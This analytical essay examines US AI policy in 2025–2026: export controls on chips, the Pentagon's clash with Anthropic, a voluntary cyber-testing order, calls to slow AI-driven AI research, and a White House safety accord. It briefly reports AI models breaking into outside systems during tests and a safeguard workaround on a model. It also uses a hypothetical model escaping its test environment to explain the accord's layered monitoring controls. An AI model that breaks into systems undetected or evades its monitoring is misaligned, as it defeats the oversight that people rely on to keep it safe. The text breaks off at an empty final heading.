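In his last week in office, Biden published a rule on "AI diffusion" that would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes tiers of countries, with 18 in the top one and limits on how much computing power many others could import. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial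 Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

The repeal fits the aim of selling worldwide, but it also ended a control that could have been useful after a warning. Biden's rule covered the weights of advanced models, the files that hold what a model has learned, so the government could have stopped a company from sending a self-improving model abroad.

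Older restrictions on China stayed in place. On the day of the repeal, the department also issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law. The guidance hurt a Chinese chipmaker and protected Nvidia's foreign market, so it is consistent with two of the aims.

Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a Gulf tour on which he promoted large AI deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates to each buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. That is enough for a sizeable data centre, though the largest American companies buy many times more.

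Policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet Biden's limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on stock it could no longer sell. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, but he excluded Blackwell chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power by the measure export officials use. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions, including a cap on China's purchases at half of what American customers bought.

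Few of these chips seem to have arrived. In July 2026 an official statement described H200 exports so far as "minimal". This is weak evidence that Washington decided to hold back, because Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. The decision to offer the H200 is better evidence of what Washington wanted.

### Why would a country in a race sell chips to its rival?

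Selling the H200 to China would be a strange choice for a country that wanted to reach AGI first. Computing power is one of America's clearest advantages over China, and factories can make only so many advanced chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories have 10 million of them and Chinese laboratories have 2 million. If the next 2 million go to American laboratories, the ratio rises from 5:1 to 6:1, but if they go to Chinese laboratories, it falls to 2.5:1.

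Self-accelerating AI would make such a sale riskier for the United States. Once AI does much of the research, a laboratory's chips determine how many AI researchers it can run as well as how many experiments it can try. A Chinese laboratory with good algorithms and too few chips would gain a great deal from each shipment.

The administration defends the sales by saying they keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Each sale also denies Huawei a customer and gives Nvidia income for research. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while the best chips stayed in the United States.

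He has a point about Huawei, since a complete ban gives it an enormous protected market. But dependence is only useful to Washington if it is willing to cut China off, and chips already there would keep working for years after the last shipment. Beijing's reluctance to buy also suggests it understood the plan.

The argument for selling chips to China depends most on how long the race lasts. In a 15-year race, keeping Chinese customers could matter more than a temporary gap in computing power. But if AI might take over AI research within two years, few people would sell chips now to keep customers later. The officials who made this argument in 2025 therefore probably did not expect a short race to AGI.

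### What did the November 2026 rule change?

Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China tightened. A company based in China could not buy the best chips but appeared free to rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had said that selling computing time was a service outside those controls.

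On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H200s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

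That is a strict limit for anyone training a frontier model. If 750 H200s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. But the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese laboratory might still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places. This would work poorly for training one large model, but better for running thousands of copies of an existing one, as automated research would require.

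The rule applies to data centres that already have their chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says those serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Officials also formally repealed the diffusion rule, 18 months after they stopped enforcing it.

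This rule is the strongest evidence that Washington wants to deny China computing power, but the government was apparently divided over it. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

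The rule came out six days after Anthropic said that its AI research was accelerating dramatically. Lawyers had long been waiting for it, so the timing is probably a coincidence. The rule matters for a later warning because Chinese companies now need Washington's permission both to buy H200s and to rent them in quantity, and officials could refuse new licences within days without asking Congress.

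### What did Hegseth order the military to do?

Military policy has been more consistent. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He wanted the military to use new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

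Of the seven projects meant to set the pace, one would develop AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

Hegseth told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not always do what people intend. That priority is defensible for a chatbot that drafts memos but much harder to defend for a system that helps choose targets, and Hegseth did not distinguish between them. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, another strategy, which covers warships and Marine units, adopts the same trade-off.

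Hegseth never mentioned AGI. He left building better models to companies and concentrated on using whatever they released. The military has an interest in early releases because the 30 days begin only when a model becomes public. If a company responded to a warning by holding back its best model, the military would wait longer for it.

He also ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused the clause.

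### How did the dispute with Anthropic begin?

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top secret clearance and, from July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told it to drop its restrictions on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

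On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business. Hegseth said he might instead force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the USCC's proposed DX rating. Using the Act would have meant treating Claude as too important to do without, even though the Pentagon was also threatening to treat it as too dangerous to use.

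Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

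### What have the courts decided?

Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but she found that the company could not access a model once it was deployed. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing the Constitution requires. She struck down the first designation and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

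Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable objection to buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

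On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

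The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now reaches almost any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

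### What was the pressure for?

The dispute shows that this administration will coerce a leading American laboratory, even at some disadvantage to itself. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei in person. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was hurrying to move to other companies' models. The department spent months removing some of the best AI, despite its own instruction to use the latest AI within 30 days.

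The Pentagon wanted to remove Anthropic's limits, and no official asked the company to build more slowly or test more carefully. But the limits may not have been the main issue. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI's terms may be weaker than they sound, and Amodei reportedly dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Or Hegseth may have objected mostly to a supplier claiming the right to decide and arguing about it in the press. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Lin found that the government wanted to make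 an example of the company.

A president who decided to slow AI down could not do it with the same tools. A blacklisted company loses customers but can keep training models with investors' money. The Defense Production Act is more promising, since Biden used it to make laboratories report on their training. But Hegseth only threatened to use it, so no court has ruled on what the government could use it to make an unwilling laboratory do.

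The dispute may also have made a warning harder to deliver. Trump had called Anthropic "out-of-control" in February, and in November the company reported dramatic acceleration. On the day of that report, a think tank aligned with Trump was already using Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI to support the Pentagon's case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Other laboratories could reasonably conclude that a frank public warning may be used as evidence against them.

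### Which of the four aims fits best?

The record best fits a goal of selling American AI worldwide. That goal explains the repeal of the diffusion rule, the Gulf licences, the offer of H200s to China and the export programme that Trump created with the Action Plan. Some decisions on China may have had simpler motives. The H20 reversal came during trade talks in which Washington wanted rare earth minerals, and the government's share of the revenue was attractive in itself.

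Fast military adoption fits the record second best. It describes Hegseth's department well, apart from the months spent removing Claude, but explains little about chips. Denying China computing power was always part of the policy, as the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China shows, and became a larger part with the November rule. Reaching AGI first fits worst, because a government with that aim would hardly have offered its main rival better chips or tried to cut a leading laboratory off from its customers.

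A government that mainly wants to sell AI does not have to oppose every slowdown. If work on the next generation of models stopped for a few months, Nvidia could keep exporting chips and laboratories could keep selling their existing models. Officials would have much more to lose from a pause that limited chip production or convinced foreign buyers that American AI was unsafe.

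## How did the White House react to a model with dangerous cyber capabilities?

In April 2026, soon after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, it identified thousands of unfixed flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and gave it only to vetted partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search critical software for such flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports the company's warning that rival laboratories could have comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

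Mythos was the first serious test of the dominance posture, though a fairly easy one. Cyber attacks were already on Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, and Anthropic had held the model back voluntarily, so officials did not have to overrule an American company. They still had to decide what to do about the next such model, whose developer might be less careful.

### What did officials do first?

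In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, met once with technology and cyber companies and once with trade groups to discuss the security risks of advanced models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a framework for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use.

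Some officials wanted to go further. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* describes an earlier draft order that would have required developers to give the government early access to new models. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 82% of American voters supported this requirement. Some officials also wanted to make a review before release a condition of government contracts. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

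By the third week of May, the draft executive order made participation voluntary. The full text appears in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with selected partners, and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that a serious government response could hardly be milder.

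### Why did Trump call off the signing?

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, the White House cancelled it. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

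David Sacks had phoned Trump shortly before. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in late March, according to Fortune (2026), but still had influence with him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory.

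OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated they favoured the voluntary system, so the industry was not united behind him. The administration was divided too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign, while Semafor reported that the objections appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in Vance's office. Outside government, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just asked the president for compulsory testing.

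Trump may have had other reasons besides the one he stated. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and Gizmodo cites reports that he didn't have all the chief executives he wanted at the ceremony. But his stated reason matches what Sacks reportedly told him, and it is a plain expression of the dominance posture.

That argument was weak against this draft, because a developer could keep training a model, and using it for its own research, while officials tested it. A 90-day delay would have taken away up to half of the American lead in models that people can buy, which CAISI later measured at six months over the best Chinese open-weight model. It would have had little effect on the lead in models that laboratories have, though developers would have lost some revenue. The practical objections were better. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that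 developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models to examine at any one time if each had used the full 90 days, or about two with a 30-day limit.

### What did Trump sign on 2 June?

Trump signed the order in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The text is almost the same as the draft.

| | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
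|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department official consulted | Director of NIST | Secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |

Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's client note, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and Vance's former counsel, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". That seems right, because the appeal to America's lead stopped a ceremony and cut 60 days from a voluntary review but did not prevent the review.

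Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also wanted to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use AI for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that he added no money for this. It also describes a presidential memorandum from three days later, in which Trump told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

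The review of new models is in Section 3 of the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and decide what score is high enough to matter. Trump gave them 60 days, until 1 August.
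2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. If the answer is yes, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, for example by finding flaws in their own software.
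5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely. Trump wrote that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. A developer that plans to share a model with partners on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. If the partners then needed six weeks to repair their systems, the public might get the model in mid-November. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, and the developer chooses all these dates.

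Trump did not say what should happen if the testers found something alarming. Just Security notes that the order does not state the purpose of the 30 days, although press reports suggest that officials would use them to find and address weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service listed three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the time might be too short.

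Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain control over much more than security. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the choice of partners against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Sanders was right that the order doesn't require developers to do anything. Thierer and Londoño were worried about what officials might do with their other powers, and an example soon followed.

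### Did the government ask only for access?

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

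Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which gave them the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Trump's refusal of compulsory licensing did not prevent it, because he had said only that Section 3 of his order created no such power, and the department acted under export law.

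Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models had been off the market for nearly three weeks. Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but said this was not how it preferred to release models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company judged GPT-5.6 to be below the critical level of cyber risk in its own safety policy.

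The general release came on 9 July, about two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission, saying the company did not need it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The restrictions on Anthropic would be ambiguous on their own, because the administration was already fighting the company in court and may have welcomed a reason to act. The request to OpenAI makes the security concern more believable, since OpenAI had Pentagon contracts and no comparable dispute with the government. Both restrictions kept leading American products from paying customers while competitors were trying to catch up, so they are stronger evidence of the administration's priorities than anything Trump said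 on 21 May.

Trump refused to sign a voluntary 90-day review, saying it might get in the way of America's lead. Three weeks later, his administration contradicted him by taking two of the most capable American models off the market without notice. His fear of losing the lead affected the general rule much more than the response to a specific danger. From the order alone, the government seemed to want access rather than delay, but in June it used delay twice.

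In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise in a crisis and go too far. It did improvise in June, but outsiders cannot judge whether it went too far because they cannot judge how dangerous the workaround was. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A laboratory considering reporting a danger in its own model could not have known whether officials would respond with a friendly test or a ban.

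### What became of the framework?

The order gave agencies until 1 August to replace this improvised approach with a framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready on time but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies, and the White House indicated that only participants would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

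It is also unclear which companies have joined the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the briefing, but adds that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists the same five and Microsoft as participants. There appears to be no official list, and no public evidence that a developer has delayed or changed a release because of the framework. The known delays came in June and July, before the framework existed.

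Some secrecy makes sense, because if the tests were public, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which methods work. But the government could publish the rules on who is covered, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal without revealing the tests. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody outside the process can know the criteria or the reasons for a decision. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer would have good reason to cooperate whatever the framework said.

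That pressure works only on companies that need something from Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. The framework also expressly places no restrictions on open models after their release, so it would not restrict an open-weight model with abilities like Mythos's once a Chinese laboratory had published it.

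### Would this system catch automated AI research?

Trump ordered a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and did not mention AI research, so the benchmark would detect self-accelerating AI only by accident, if at all. The secret framework could cover more, though the AI Now Institute thought the leaked parts missed many of the main concerns about AI safety.

A model that can do AI research is likely to be very good at writing software, so it might also pass the cyber threshold. The NSA would then hear about it and could get access. But the NSA's testers would be looking for the model's ability to attack computers, and would not necessarily ask how much of the developer's own research it was doing. The monitoring bill that Whitesides and Harrigan introduced in August would add that question to CAISI's agreements, but not to the NSA's benchmark.

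A bigger problem is that the 30 days of access come before a planned release, while self-acceleration happens inside the laboratory and doesn't require a release. A company could use its best model to build the next one for a year, release neither, and never reach the third step of the process. It may ask the government about a model still in development but isn't required to.

Holding back a release would not slow self-acceleration much either. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public made attacks on browsers less likely because outsiders couldn't use it, but Anthropic's own researchers could, and self-acceleration depends mainly on them. A company that cannot sell its newest model may even shift some computing power from customers to research, although it will have less income to fund it.

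The export letter of 12 June came closer to slowing AI development, because it applied to employees as well as customers. In a hypothetical laboratory where 400 of the 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals, a similar letter barring them from the best model would immediately slow much of the research. But the other 600 could carry on, as could any AI agents they supervised. A rule about employees' nationality would slow research less as AI did more of it by itself.

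The government also knew what it wanted from Anthropic in June, and it lifted the controls once the company added safeguards. After a warning of self-accelerating AI, officials would have no comparable fix to request, so they would find it harder to decide when to end a restriction.

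## How did the White House answer the 2026 calls to slow AI that builds AI?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build AI began publicly asking for a slowdown, partly because AI was taking over AI research. Their appeals come closer to a warning of self-accelerating AI than any others Trump has publicly answered.

### Who asked for a slowdown?

On 28 July employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He wanted companies to develop new models more slowly until safeguards caught up, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. He thought the best way to do this was to regulate every frontier company in the United States, requiring transparency, outside audits and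 evaluators permanently based inside each laboratory. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed and promised to let such evaluators into OpenAI.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress on his concerns. On 28 September he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, published a warning paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer, and that some of the targets never noticed.

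An official who shared Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for rules had less reason to distrust Hinton and Bengio, who don't run a laboratory that could profit from such rules. But the two were making public arguments for a policy, and METR did not publish its measurements from inside Anthropic until November, so in September an official could reject the request without having to dispute much evidence.

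### How did Trump reply?

Axios reported that by 14 September, within two days of Amodei's essay, Trump had first replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September, a day after his government announced a dialogue with China about AI, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September, the morning after the researchers' paper, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He was presenting America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

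Only the first of these remarks is close enough to a particular warning, in time and subject, to count clearly as an answer to it. None of the three bound Trump to anything, but they rule out the explanation that he simply does what technology executives want. His decision in May to cancel the signing of his testing order after calls from Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk might seem to support that explanation. But in September he refused to slow down even though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all endorsed pacing the frontier.

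Trump's vow not to stifle AI leaves room for government intervention. The opening of his June order on cyber testing, as published by the White House, includes the phrase "we refuse to stifle this innovation", yet ten days after he signed it, his Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market. The guardrail remark also leaves room for intervention, because a president who regards himself as the guardrail is claiming the right to step in, though he has not said what would make him do it.

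### What did the companies promise in the Accord?

Later on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The document fits on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. It sets out four layers of control. Suppose that a model in training finds a way out of its test environment:

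1. The company's internal controls should detect the escape. The signatories wanted companies to monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that the alarm worked and make sure that engineers fix the problem.
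3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company deals with whatever they find.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force. The signatories set no penalties and put no federal agency in charge of supervising them, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they did not choose a common auditor or testing method, and PYMNTS reports that companies need not publish their audit results.

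The most detailed criticism comes from a former member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates security conditions with companies when foreigners invest in them. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the writer objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place, so nobody could prove that a company had broken its commitment. The only thing the companies "will" do is meet regularly and establish standards. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the signatories also said they were "committed" to the controls and audits, in a closing line quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the writer's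 larger point still holds, because nothing in the Accord changes the commercial reasons to keep building more capable models.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". Other critics objected that it was vague. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it lets companies define safety for themselves. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI regulation, noted that the signatories had not defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

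Zuckerberg defended it as "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review. National Law Review's assessment was milder than the critics' and singled out the outside audits. Banks and manufacturers have long accepted that managers should not be the only ones checking whether their own controls work, and the largest AI companies had now endorsed the same principle.

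How much the audits add is open to dispute. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large laboratories, claims that all of them already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, signing required little new of them. A written promise could still matter if a company later wanted to drop an audit to save time, because it would have to explain why. An outside auditor might also notice that AI was doing most of a laboratory's research. But the Accord's audits cover controls on hacking, biology and chemistry, and the auditors report to the company's board rather than the government.

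AI Central also shares Vance's suspicion that large companies want rules that burden smaller competitors. The signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law, and they would already comply with such a law. It could burden smaller competitors, but that motive explains the Accord poorly, because Amodei had asked for binding rules on every frontier company, which would have burdened competitors much sooner. The newsletter also notes that the signatories promised less than they had publicly demanded in September, though its only examples are Anthropic and OpenAI. The Accord's weakness therefore probably reflects what the White House would accept more than what Amodei wanted.

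The Accord left out Amodei's main request. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, pointed out that the signatories did not mention pacing the frontier. Amodei signed anyway, but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, writing that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Biden administration made similar deals, obtaining voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The former CFIUS official considers those commitments more detailed. Relying on voluntary promises therefore doesn't necessarily make a White House hostile to safety, though the models of 2023 couldn't break into other companies' computers.

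The law firm also warns that competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The regular meetings under the Accord could lead to similar claims, and the Accord cannot protect the companies because it has no legal force. If each laboratory will slow down only when the others do, they may need the government's help even for a voluntary slowdown.

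### Why did the White House rename AI?

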